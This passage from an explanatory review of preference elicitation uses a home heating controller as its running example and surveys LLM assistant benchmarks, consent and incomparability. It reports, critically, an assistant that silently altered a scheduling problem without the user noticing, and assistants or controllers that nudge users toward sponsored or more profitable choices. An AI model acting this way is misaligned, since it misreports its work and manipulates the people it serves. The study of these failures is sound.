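Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, argue that if people form preferences while answering questions, software that asks fewer questions leaves them with a half-formed preference. Suppose the controller has data on similar households and correctly predicts that this tenant, after careful thought, would pay €8 a degree. It picks B, but the tenant hasn't done that thinking and may see no reason to accept the choice. The value-of-information formula leaves out this drawback because it counts only what the controller learns from a question, not what the user learns by answering it. Carenini and Poole suggest that a detailed explanation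 of the advice might make up for the missing questions.

### Ask, show or explain

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, divide the features of a product by what a person needs in order to judge them. They borrow the three types from the economics of information and match each to something an assistant can do:

| Type of feature | What the user needs | What the assistant does | Heating example |
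|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Asks | Is anyone home on weekdays? |
| Experience | To see or try it | Shows examples | Is 19°C comfortable in the evening? |
| Credence | Knowledge they lack | Explains | Could 17°C cause damp in this building? |

A question alone can settle a search feature, although examples and explanations can too. The other two types need more than a question. The type depends on the person as well as the feature. For example, someone who has spent ten winters in the flat can say straight away whether 19°C is comfortable.

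To check this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, material and neckline, participants could state a preference, say that they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once; 11 people asked for both examples and explanations, and the other 14 asked for only one kind. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

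These figures are encouraging but don't show how much the help contributed. Some people might have answered the second time anyway, and no comparison group got the same question twice without help. But the researchers counted "I don't care" as a settled preference before the help and not after it, which could make the help look less effective than it was. The study also covered one feature at a time, so nobody had to say how much more they would pay for softer wool.

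Researchers differ on how early to show examples. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), people chose which replies they wanted from a recommendation assistant. They mostly preferred questions about features at the start and concrete items later, once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. The study measured which replies people liked, but they might have found something better if they had seen examples sooner.

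Pu, Faltings and Torrens argue in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation* for showing users examples early, because people often notice a preference only when a proposal violates it. A traveller may not think to mention an airport they dislike until they see a flight that stops there. One of the researchers' flight-booking programs asks only for a destination and a range of dates, then shows one of 30 possible trips in detail and lets the user object to any part of it.

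Asking people for more than they know at the start can force them to guess. Pu and colleagues give the example of a traveller from Geneva who has to be in Frankfurt by 3 p.m. If the form asks for a departure time, they might enter 9 a.m. and never see the non-stop flight at noon. Similarly, a heating user who knows only that they want a warm kitchen at seven would have to guess when the boiler should start. The controller should ask only the few questions that anyone can answer, and then show the user an option.

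### Shopping with a half-formed preference

Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a benchmark in which language models help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. At the start, the average clothes shopper has a preference on only 4 of the 37 features that matter for the item they want. The model can talk to the shopper for up to five turns. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The model succeeds only if it recommends the right item and the shopper has learned enough to recognise it.

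None of the five models succeeded more than 56% of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation.

Unformed preferences explain only part of that drop. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% even with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

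The models' instructions described the three types of feature, yet none of the models offered explanations unprompted. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. Models often showed items but described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

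The gain would probably be smaller in a real shop. A simulated shopper forms a preference about a feature as soon as the model mentions it in a suitable way, while a person would struggle to take in a list of 77 features. In another respect, the benchmark may be too hard. The researchers used each shopper's past purchases to decide which features the shopper could judge without help. By this method, only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers could answer a plain question about price, even though the researchers give price as an example of a search feature.

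A bigger limitation of CoShop for studying conflicting goals is that each shopper's preferences are the features of a hidden target item. Shoppers become aware of these preferences one at a time and never change their minds. The target has everything they want, so they never have to give up a softer fabric for a lower price. The heating user has no such target, because no setting gives 21°C for €30. CoShop therefore tests whether an assistant can help people discover which features they care about, but not whether it can help them weigh one against another.

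### Learning from proposals

The goals do conflict in *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, April 2026), where assistants help set the starting times of ten schools in San Francisco. Each school can start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 59,049 possible schedules. Spreading the schools over the three times means the district needs fewer buses, but families face bigger changes. Each principal, parent or official also has a preferred time for one school.

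The researchers compared four assistants, all running on GPT-4.1, with 436 simulated stakeholders each. An assistant succeeded if the conversation reached a schedule with the stakeholder's highest possible score.

| Assistant | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its own code, with no briefing | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| Writes code after a briefing on the problem | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| Also receives each schedule in readable form | 54.8% | 6.1 |
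| Uses four ready-made tools instead of writing code | 65.1% | 6.5 |

The tools let the assistant fix or forbid a school's starting time, change the weights of the two district-wide goals, and set or remove a limit on either goal. With GPT-5, the gap between the assistant with tools and the one with no briefing narrowed to 18.6 percentage points (63.3% against 44.7%).

One conversation shows why the tools helped. A simulated principal wanted their school to start at 9:30 but also wanted smaller changes across the district. The assistant with tools reported that the average change could not go below 16 minutes if the school started at 9:30. It offered to relax the limit, try 8:40, or protect particular schools from disruption. With the same principal, an assistant that wrote its own code changed the problem so that one school no longer needed a starting time, and the principal had no way of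 noticing. A heating controller should likewise calculate its options with tested code, because a user who sees wrong prices will form a preference about options that don't exist.

When the assistant with tools could respond only once, its success rate was 16.7%. This rose to 26.3% when stakeholders tried to tell it everything in their first message, and to 65.1% with a full conversation. Drossman and colleagues see this as evidence that people discover their preferences by reacting to proposals.

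However, the stakeholders were language models whose instructions included a table of what each outcome was worth to them. They could also use a program to check whether a proposed schedule was the best possible for them. A full conversation gave the assistant several attempts with a reliable check on each, which would raise the success rate even if nobody discovered anything. The quality of the check also mattered. The assistant succeeded with 76.1% of the stakeholders who spoke precisely and got detailed feedback, but with only 44.0% of those who spoke vaguely and learned only whether a schedule was the best. A tenant who doesn't know what a degree is worth has no program to check a proposal against.

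The real project behind the experiment gives better support for the idea. Principals, parents and officials in San Francisco explored possible schedules with interactive spreadsheets, and Drossman and colleagues report that many learned what they would accept only when they saw a concrete proposal. An earlier attempt to change school times in Boston had failed because the people affected felt left out.

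### Preferences that emerge or give way

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark, simulates users whose preferences emerge in different ways as they shop or book a trip. The table shows the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models, for each kind of preference. A score of 1 means the model's choices fully satisfied the preferences of that kind.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
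|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The user doesn't give their shoe size until asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | The user wants a king-size room but would accept another | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | The user wants a colour that is out of stock | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | The user wants carbon-fibre plates in their running shoes once they hear of them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in at most 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. The score for flexible preferences is high partly because a model gets some credit even when it doesn't meet them. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for all models in both settings, but several models, including Sonnet 4.5, did worse on unachievable ones in travel. In travel, a model can also satisfy a triggered preference without uncovering it, because the option that meets all the user's other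 preferences also meets the triggered one.

In a variant of the test, the models had to say before each step whether they were unsure about any preference. This hardly helped the GPT and Claude models, and it led weaker models to ask so many questions that they often ran out of turns. Listing the best action under each possible preference, as GPT-6 Astra did for Li and colleagues, may not help here either, because a model can't list preferences about a feature that neither it nor the user has thought of. The model has to describe what it finds, including details that nobody asked about.

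The most relevant case for the heating controller is a user whose first choice is unachievable. In *ACCORD*, such users mention their second choice only after the assistant explains that the first isn't available. If the controller picks the nearest option without explaining this, the user may never mention what they would prefer instead.

*ACCORD* fixes these second choices and triggered preferences before the conversation starts, so its users reveal their preferences in stages but don't reconsider them. It doesn't test cases like a tenant who chooses 21°C, sees the bill and then decides that a degree isn't worth €9. The models in all three experiments are also older than GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may do better.

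### A conversation about the cold week

Suppose the tenant answers "I don't know" when the controller asks them to choose between A and B. It could continue like this:

1. *Ask what the tenant can already answer.* The controller asks when they are usually at home and whether there is a temperature they can't go below. Suppose they are home every evening and have no firm minimum.
2. *Show the options.* It lists all three settings with their costs, and offers to run the heating at 19°C on Monday and 21°C on Tuesday. If the cost is spread evenly over the week, the warmer day costs €2.57 more.
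3. *Explain what the trial can't show.* A whole week at 21°C costs €18 more than a week at 19°C, and four such weeks cost €72 more. A week at 17°C saves another €12, and the controller explains whether damp is a risk at that temperature.
4. *Ask again.* "Now that you have tried both, would you rather pay €60 for a week at 21°C or €42 for a week at 19°C?"
5. *Say what the answer implies.* If the tenant picks A, the controller says, "So 2 extra degrees are worth at least €18 a week to you. Does that sound right?"
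6. *Store the answer as provisional.* The controller keeps it together with the question, and returns to it when the bill arrives.

The trial costs little compared with a wrong choice. A tenant who would pay €12 a degree loses €6 by spending the week at 19°C. But the order can affect the result, since 19°C may feel colder after a day at 21°C than it did before. Returning to 19°C on Wednesday would let the tenant judge it again.

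In step 3, the controller should help the tenant work out what the figures mean to them. Gregory and colleagues criticise surveys that describe a project in detail but don't establish which aspects of it people value. The tenant may care little about "€18" until they think about what else they would do with the money, or about "19°C" until they picture an evening at their desk. The controller can ask what they would otherwise spend the €18 on, without suggesting an answer.

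Step 5 is useful because people tend to avoid thinking about trade-offs. One remedy Carenini and Poole list is giving people feedback on the weights their answers imply. Without this feedback, the tenant could choose A because warmth is pleasant and never consider whether the warmth is worth the price.

### When help becomes steering

An assistant that helps people form a preference can also influence which preference they form. The controller could describe option A as costing "€2.57 a day more" than B, or "43% more". Both are accurate, but the daily figure makes the difference sound smaller, so an energy company that profits from warmer homes would probably choose it.

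*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this kind of influence in shopping. With all four versions of a chat assistant, people chose sponsored products more often than in the study's baseline, even when the assistant only ranked those products higher. The size of the increase depended on how the assistant promoted the products and how openly it did so.

Preferences may also shift when nobody is trying to change them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. The paper reports that AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. The experiment varied the conversation topic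 and whether people typed or spoke, but not how hard the assistant argued for itself. A month of talking to a heating assistant might similarly change how much people want it to decide for them.

This matters because the user's agreement entitles the controller to spend the user's money. In *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (2006), the philosopher Douglas MacLean describes consent as a basic part of moral justification, because consent separates employment from servitude and surgery from assault. If the energy company shaped the preference that led the tenant to agree, that agreement is a weaker justification for the bill.

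Gregory and colleagues would reply that people's preferences are influenced even when they are left alone. A bare choice question favours the more prominent goal, and asking nothing leaves the user with whatever default the designer picked. They therefore argue, in a comparison with architects that Slovic cites, that the person who asks should help to build "a defensible expression of value". They also want the process to leave out considerations that shouldn't count. For instance, they expect people to value damage to a habitat very differently depending on whether nature or a company they detest caused it, although the law may treat the cause as irrelevant to a legal claim.

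An architect normally works for the client, but a controller supplied by the energy company also works for the company, whose interests may differ from the tenant's. An architect also has to follow a building code that someone else wrote. Carenini and Poole describe an early attempt at a "building code" for preferences, which lists common faults in how people form them and a remedy for each.

Designers can reduce the risk with balanced examples. The controller should show at least one warmer and one cheaper alternative, describe them in equal detail and vary which comes first. The designer still has some influence through the choice of settings. Option B (19°C) is in the middle of a list of 17°C, 19°C and 21°C, but option A (21°C) is in the middle if the list is 19°C, 21°C and 23°C. If some users prefer the middle of a list, the company could sell more heat by showing the second one. A fixed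 rule, such as always including the cheapest setting that meets the user's minimum temperature, would prevent this.

The controller can also give reasons on both sides, such as "At 21°C you could sit at your desk without a jumper" and "At 19°C you would keep €18". The reasons should be equally specific, but giving both sides equal space can mislead if the facts clearly favour one. If 17°C would cause damp, the controller should say so plainly without searching for a counterargument.

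Before the tenant answers, the controller should disclose that the supplier earns more if the tenant chooses 21°C, so that the tenant can judge the advice with its source in mind. But people who know about a conflict of interest may still not know how much it has changed their answer, so they may correct for it too little or too much.

The remaining safeguard is to let users revise their choice, but asking whether they are happy with it may not reveal much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants could keep the product they had chosen or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the condition, and the differences were not statistically significant. The study concludes that persuaded participants backed their choices as much as the others did. A non-significant result can't prove that, but it suggests that people who have been steered may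 stand by their choice. The researchers also let participants change their decision after learning which products were sponsored, which is a better model for the controller. When the bill arrives, the controller should show the tenant what B would have cost, give the difference per day and as a percentage, and then ask again.

These safeguards depend on a designer who wants to use them. MacLean notes that democratic governments regulate when unequal power or new technology threatens people's ability to consent. A regulator could require energy companies to record the wordings they tried and how much heat they sold with each. A tenant sees only one version of the conversation, so they can't tell whether the company picked it because it was the clearest or the most profitable.

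## Testing the answer and acting when the user cannot rank the goals

A user who picks A over B implies that a degree is worth more than €9 to them. The controller can check this in four steps before relying on it:

1. *Ask the same thing in a second form.* What would 21°C have to cost to be exactly as good as 19°C for €42? An answer above €60 agrees with the choice.
2. *Repeat a question later.* Ask again a few days afterwards, with the options in a different order so that the user considers them afresh.
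3. *Play back the implied trade-off rate.* If the answers suggest €10 a degree, spell out what follows: the user would pay up to €20 for 2 more degrees.
4. *Vary the weight.* Work out the best option for somewhat higher and lower rates, and see whether it changes.

Step 4, varying the inputs within plausible limits, is called sensitivity analysis, and Salo and Hämäläinen recommend it in *Preference Programming* (2004). It takes none of the user's time and shows which disagreements between answers change the setting. For example, answers of €10 and €14 a degree both lead to A, but an answer of €8 leads to a different setting.

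### Showing the user a contradiction

Suppose the user picks A over B but then says that 21°C for €56 would be exactly as good as 19°C for €42. The second answer implies that 2 extra degrees are worth €14, or €7 a degree, which makes B the best option. Both answers concern the same 2 degrees, so a curved warmth score can't reconcile them.

The user may have picked A by mistake. In the logistic model with β at 20, a user who would pay €7 a degree still picks A 20% of the time, so the controller should first repeat the choice. If errors are independent, such a user would pick A twice only 4% of the time. A second A therefore suggests a real conflict, perhaps because the user gives warmth more weight when choosing than when matching.

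The controller can then show both answers in the same units: "You chose 21°C for €60 over 19°C for €42, which means paying €9 for each extra degree. You also said that 21°C would be worth €56, which is €7 a degree. Would you like to change either answer?" It should not call either answer a mistake or preselect a reply.

| What the user does | Setting this week | What the controller stores |
|---|---|---|
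| Raises the €56 to more than €60 | A | More than €9 a degree |
| Switches the choice to B | B | About €7 a degree |
| Leaves both answers as they are | A | Both answers, but no single rate |
| Can't decide | A fallback, discussed below | "Unresolved" |

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this kind of neutral confrontation. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices between gambles to follow, such as choosing X over Z if they choose X over Y and Y over Z. About 85% of participants wanted such rules to make choices for them, while about 10% accepted the reversed versions. When participants later broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choice, the rule, both or neither. They changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and changed neither in just over a third. A system that requires consistent answers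 would therefore force many people to give an answer they don't hold.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these results rule by rule and ran a new experiment on one rule with 451 people. They found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: the one about X, Y and Z, and the rule that taking away an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. They found no such evidence for the rule that someone who picks X over Y once should always do so. Repeating a question tests this rule, so a user who answers differently a week later may not think they made an error.

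Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also showed people their inconsistent choices, this time about hypothetical retirement investments. The 596 students' reconsidered choices were, on average, more consistent with almost all the rules. That is encouraging, but someone with no settled preference could also make their answers more consistent.

Another approach is to prevent contradictions. Salo and Hämäläinen describe software that shows the user what their earlier answers imply before each new question. Here, the controller would tell a user who had picked A that their matching answer must be above €60. The answers would then agree, but the controller would have no record that the user had €56 in mind. Software can also delete the fewest answers needed to remove a contradiction after it appears, but Salo and Hämäläinen warn that this may delete the answers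 the user is surest of.

Practice might prevent some contradictions without hiding them. In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, Anderson and Clemen had people express values they had been given, then practise on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. The resulting weights seemed free of the prominence effect, but they tested only two people, both managers of oyster habitats.

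### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients, three meant to be easy and three controversial, came back in every session, but the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features. They analysed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, each of the six pairs appeared twice per session.

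In the second study, people went against their own more frequent answer 12–14% of the time on the controversial pairs, and 1% of the time or less on the easy ones. The averages and spreads that the researchers report imply that if the same person were asked about a controversial pair twice, the two answers would differ even more often, nearly one time in five.

People wavered most when they gave the two patients similar priority, though this finding is somewhat circular because Boerstler and colleagues estimated the priorities partly from the same wavering answers. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since on one controversial pair people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the wavering either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on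 all five features, and people still gave the same answer 99% of the time.

A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoids that problem by estimating each person's priorities from the questions that did not repeat. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions and changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They again wavered more on close calls. The choice between A and B is a close call for users whose rate is near €9.

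Both studies also fitted a separate model to each session to see whether people's priorities had changed. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs. For a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule, the models agreed on only 89%, so more than half of the disagreement may come from fitting a model to so few answers.

Noise makes a person's answers go back and forth, even within one session, while their priorities stay much the same. After a change of mind, the new answer persists and related answers change too. If the user picks A, B, A and B on four Sundays, the controller should treat all four answers as evidence about one rate close to €9. If the user picks A, A, B and B, and explains that the bill arrived after the second Sunday, the controller should give the first two answers little or no weight.

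Some participants in the follow-up relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that a system should follow these people's later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but prefer the earlier ones if they had grown tired. Choices alone can't show which happened, so the controller should ask what changed.

The people making these hypothetical decisions about strangers had no stake in the outcome. A heating user feels the temperature and pays the bill, which could make their answers steadier or give them better reasons to change those answers.

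### Four reasons for having no answer

Some users can't choose between A and B at all. The controller should find out why, because the right response depends on the reason.

| Reason | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A small discount on either option settles the choice | Pick either one |
| Not knowing | Facts or a trial settle the choice | Show or explain, then ask again |
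| A protected value | The user objects to the trade itself, whatever the amounts | Treat the value as a limit and stop asking for its price |
| Incomparability | The user knows both options well, and a small discount settles nothing | Stop looking for an exact rate |

A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for others, especially for money. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, lists three marks of such values, from work by Jonathan Baron and others: the amount makes no difference, it matters who is asked to make the trade, and the person feels a moral obligation. Gregory also describes the related taboo trade-off, in which the question itself seems to threaten the social order. People may refuse to answer or give a meaningless number.

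A parent might react like this if asked how much money they would have to save to let the baby's room fall to 15°C. More information about energy prices won't help, and a higher offer may only cause more offence. The controller should ask for a minimum temperature for that room, but should not assume that the parent refuses every trade involving warmth. Gregory notes that people who don't want to contribute to global warming still drive to the corner shop, and feel uncomfortable about it.

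To tell indifference from incomparability, the controller can improve one option slightly. If the user can't choose between 21°C for €60 and 19°C for €42, it offers 21°C for €59 instead. A user who found the original options exactly equal should now take the warmer one, because it costs €1 less, so a user who still can't choose did not find them equal.

The improvement has to be large enough to matter to the user, so the controller should first check that they care about €1. It should also rule out ignorance, since a tenant who has never spent an evening at 19°C would be unable to choose for that reason alone. Philosophers' usual example of a hard choice is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his elderly mother. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the choice would have stayed hard even if the student could have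 predicted exactly what each option would achieve.

The controller can also measure how wide the gap is by varying the price of 21°C further. Suppose the user chooses 21°C when it costs less than €56, chooses 19°C for €42 when 21°C costs more than €66, and can't decide in between. Their answers fit any rate from €7 to €12 per degree.

A controller that stores one weight can't represent this user. At a rate of exactly €9 it would treat A and B as equal, and a one-cent discount on either would make it prefer that one. Listing the Pareto-optimal options doesn't help either because, as Wang points out, such a list includes options that are equally good, options that nobody can rank, and pairs in which one is obviously better overall. The interface therefore needs to offer "I can't rank these" as a separate answer from "equally good".

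### What it means that neither option is better

Philosophers disagree about what is true of A and B between €56 and €66. Joseph Raz holds that they are incomparable, which means that it is false that A is better, false that B is better, and false that they are equally good (Constantinescu 2011, *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*). Raz also has reasons besides the small-improvement test. According to Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, he thinks that refusing even to consider some exchanges, such as money for time with one's spouse, is part of what makes the relationship what it is. On this view, protected values and incomparability can have the same source.

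If Raz is right, there is no hidden rate for the controller to discover. It should stop asking once it has found where the gap begins and ends, and for some values it shouldn't ask for a rate at all.

Ruth Chang thinks that such options can still be compared. This user can't rank 21°C for €60 against B, but 21°C for €90 is clearly worse than B, so those two are comparable. The price can then be lowered from €90 to €60 in €1 steps. Chang argues that so small a change on one goal can't make two comparable options incomparable, so they must still be comparable at €60. Since neither is better at that price and they aren't equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

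Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing them all does.

Chang's view gives the user a larger role. Wang agrees with her that people who have no preference can often form one by deliberating, without learning any new facts. A controller built on this view would describe what A and B each offer and let the user decide between them, because a calculation can't make that decision for the user.

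John Broome's answer, in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), is that the comparison is vague. He compares a series of options like 21°C, at falling prices, with a fixed option like B. If Raz were right, "the warmer setting is better" would be false throughout the gap and true just below it. The edge of the gap ought to be fuzzy, with some prices at which the statement is neither true nor false. But at those prices it is clearly false that B is better. Broome argues that if it is false that B is better and not false that the warmer setting is, the warmer setting has the advantage and is therefore better. He gives the example of awarding a prize to the greater of two people, Exe and Wye. Anyone who concluded that it was false that Wye was greater, but not false that Exe was, would give the prize to Exe without hesitation.

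Raz's gap must therefore start at an exact cent, with no fuzzy edge. Broome finds that implausible and concludes that the gap consists entirely of vagueness, meaning that inside it "A is better" is neither true nor false. Andersson and Herlitz report that many philosophers find Broome's principle about the prize hard to accept. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without relying on that principle.

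Broome's view suggests that the controller should keep every rate from €7 to €12, and call an option better only if it is better at all of them. The controller could also lean towards A when its price is near €56, since it is then "more true" that A is better. A minority of philosophers believe that one option is in fact better and people don't know which. If they are right, it makes sense to keep asking.

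The small-improvement test can't show which account is correct, because each of them allows for a user who remains undecided at €59.

### Acting without a ranking

The system still has to act when the cold week arrives, even if the user cannot rank the options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system with several Pareto-optimal options can only weight the goals after all, break the tie arbitrarily or defer to a person, and that each of these has a serious fault. The heating example supports this, although the faults are easier to tolerate when €18 is at stake.

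*Use a range of weights.* Salo and Hämäläinen use the term preference programming for methods that work with all the weights that fit a person's answers. They first remove any option that another beats at every weight in the range. For rates from €7 to €12 a degree, w lies between 0.483 and 0.615:

| Option | Lowest value | Highest value | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.483 | 0.615 | 0.549 |
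| B | 0.538 | 0.552 | 0.545 |
| C | 0.385 | 0.517 | 0.451 |

B beats C throughout this range, so the controller can drop C. To choose between A and B, it needs a further rule, and different rules give different answers. Picking the option with the highest minimum value gives B, while picking the highest midpoint or using minimax regret gives A. The designer who selects the rule therefore makes the trade-off that the user couldn't. In a shared house, whoever wants more heat can argue for the midpoint rule. Salo and Hämäläinen recommend agreeing on the rule in advance for this reason. In their simulations, rules based on central values tended to lose the least on average, but they caution that this depends on the assumptions.

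The range must apply to the weights, not to each option's value separately. An option of 21°C for €59 is better than one of 21°C for €60 at every weight, but their ranges of value overlap, so comparing only those ranges would leave the pair unranked. *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) goes further and argues that no representation of value by intervals is compatible with options being on a par.

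The controller could take a reversible or middle option, such as starting the week at 19°C. If the user is too cold on Wednesday, they can turn the heating up, but they can't get back money spent on Monday. The middle option isn't always a good compromise, though. For someone who finds 19°C hardly more comfortable than 17°C, B costs €12 more than C for almost no benefit.

Reversible choices can also add up to a bad result. Suppose the controller accepts any option that isn't worse than an available alternative. It starts with 21°C for €58, which the user can't rank against B, and switches to B. The supplier then offers 21°C for €60. The user can't rank that against B either, so the controller switches again. Each switch was acceptable by itself, but the user now pays €2 more for the same warmth. The controller can prevent this by switching only to an option that is clearly better than the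 current one, though this favours whichever option came first.

*Handing the decision back* respects the user's authority and fits Chang's view that people can resolve such choices by deliberating, but it also returns the problem to someone who has just said they can't solve it. Wang argues that putting a human in the loop isn't enough in many settings. A self-driving car, for example, has to choose a path at every time step, balancing safety against comfort and progress. The controller has time to ask, but a weekly question that the user can't answer soon becomes a nuisance. How much deliberation to expect depends on the stakes. In Wang's view, tossing a coin seems wrong for Sartre's student but entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. For most households, choosing between 19°C and 21°C is more like choosing between the holidays.

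*The controller can follow a default agreed beforehand.* At installation, it could ask, "If you can't decide between two settings, should I use the cheaper one, the warmer one or the current one?" The user then decides how ties are broken without answering a question every week. But they choose the default before knowing which options it will decide between. Their reason for choosing it may also stop applying, so the controller should tell them each time it uses the default and offer to change it.

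For this user, the controller can combine these approaches by dropping C, starting at 19°C if the user agreed to the cheaper setting as a tie-break, and letting them turn the heating up. It should record the choice as unresolved, not as a preference for B.
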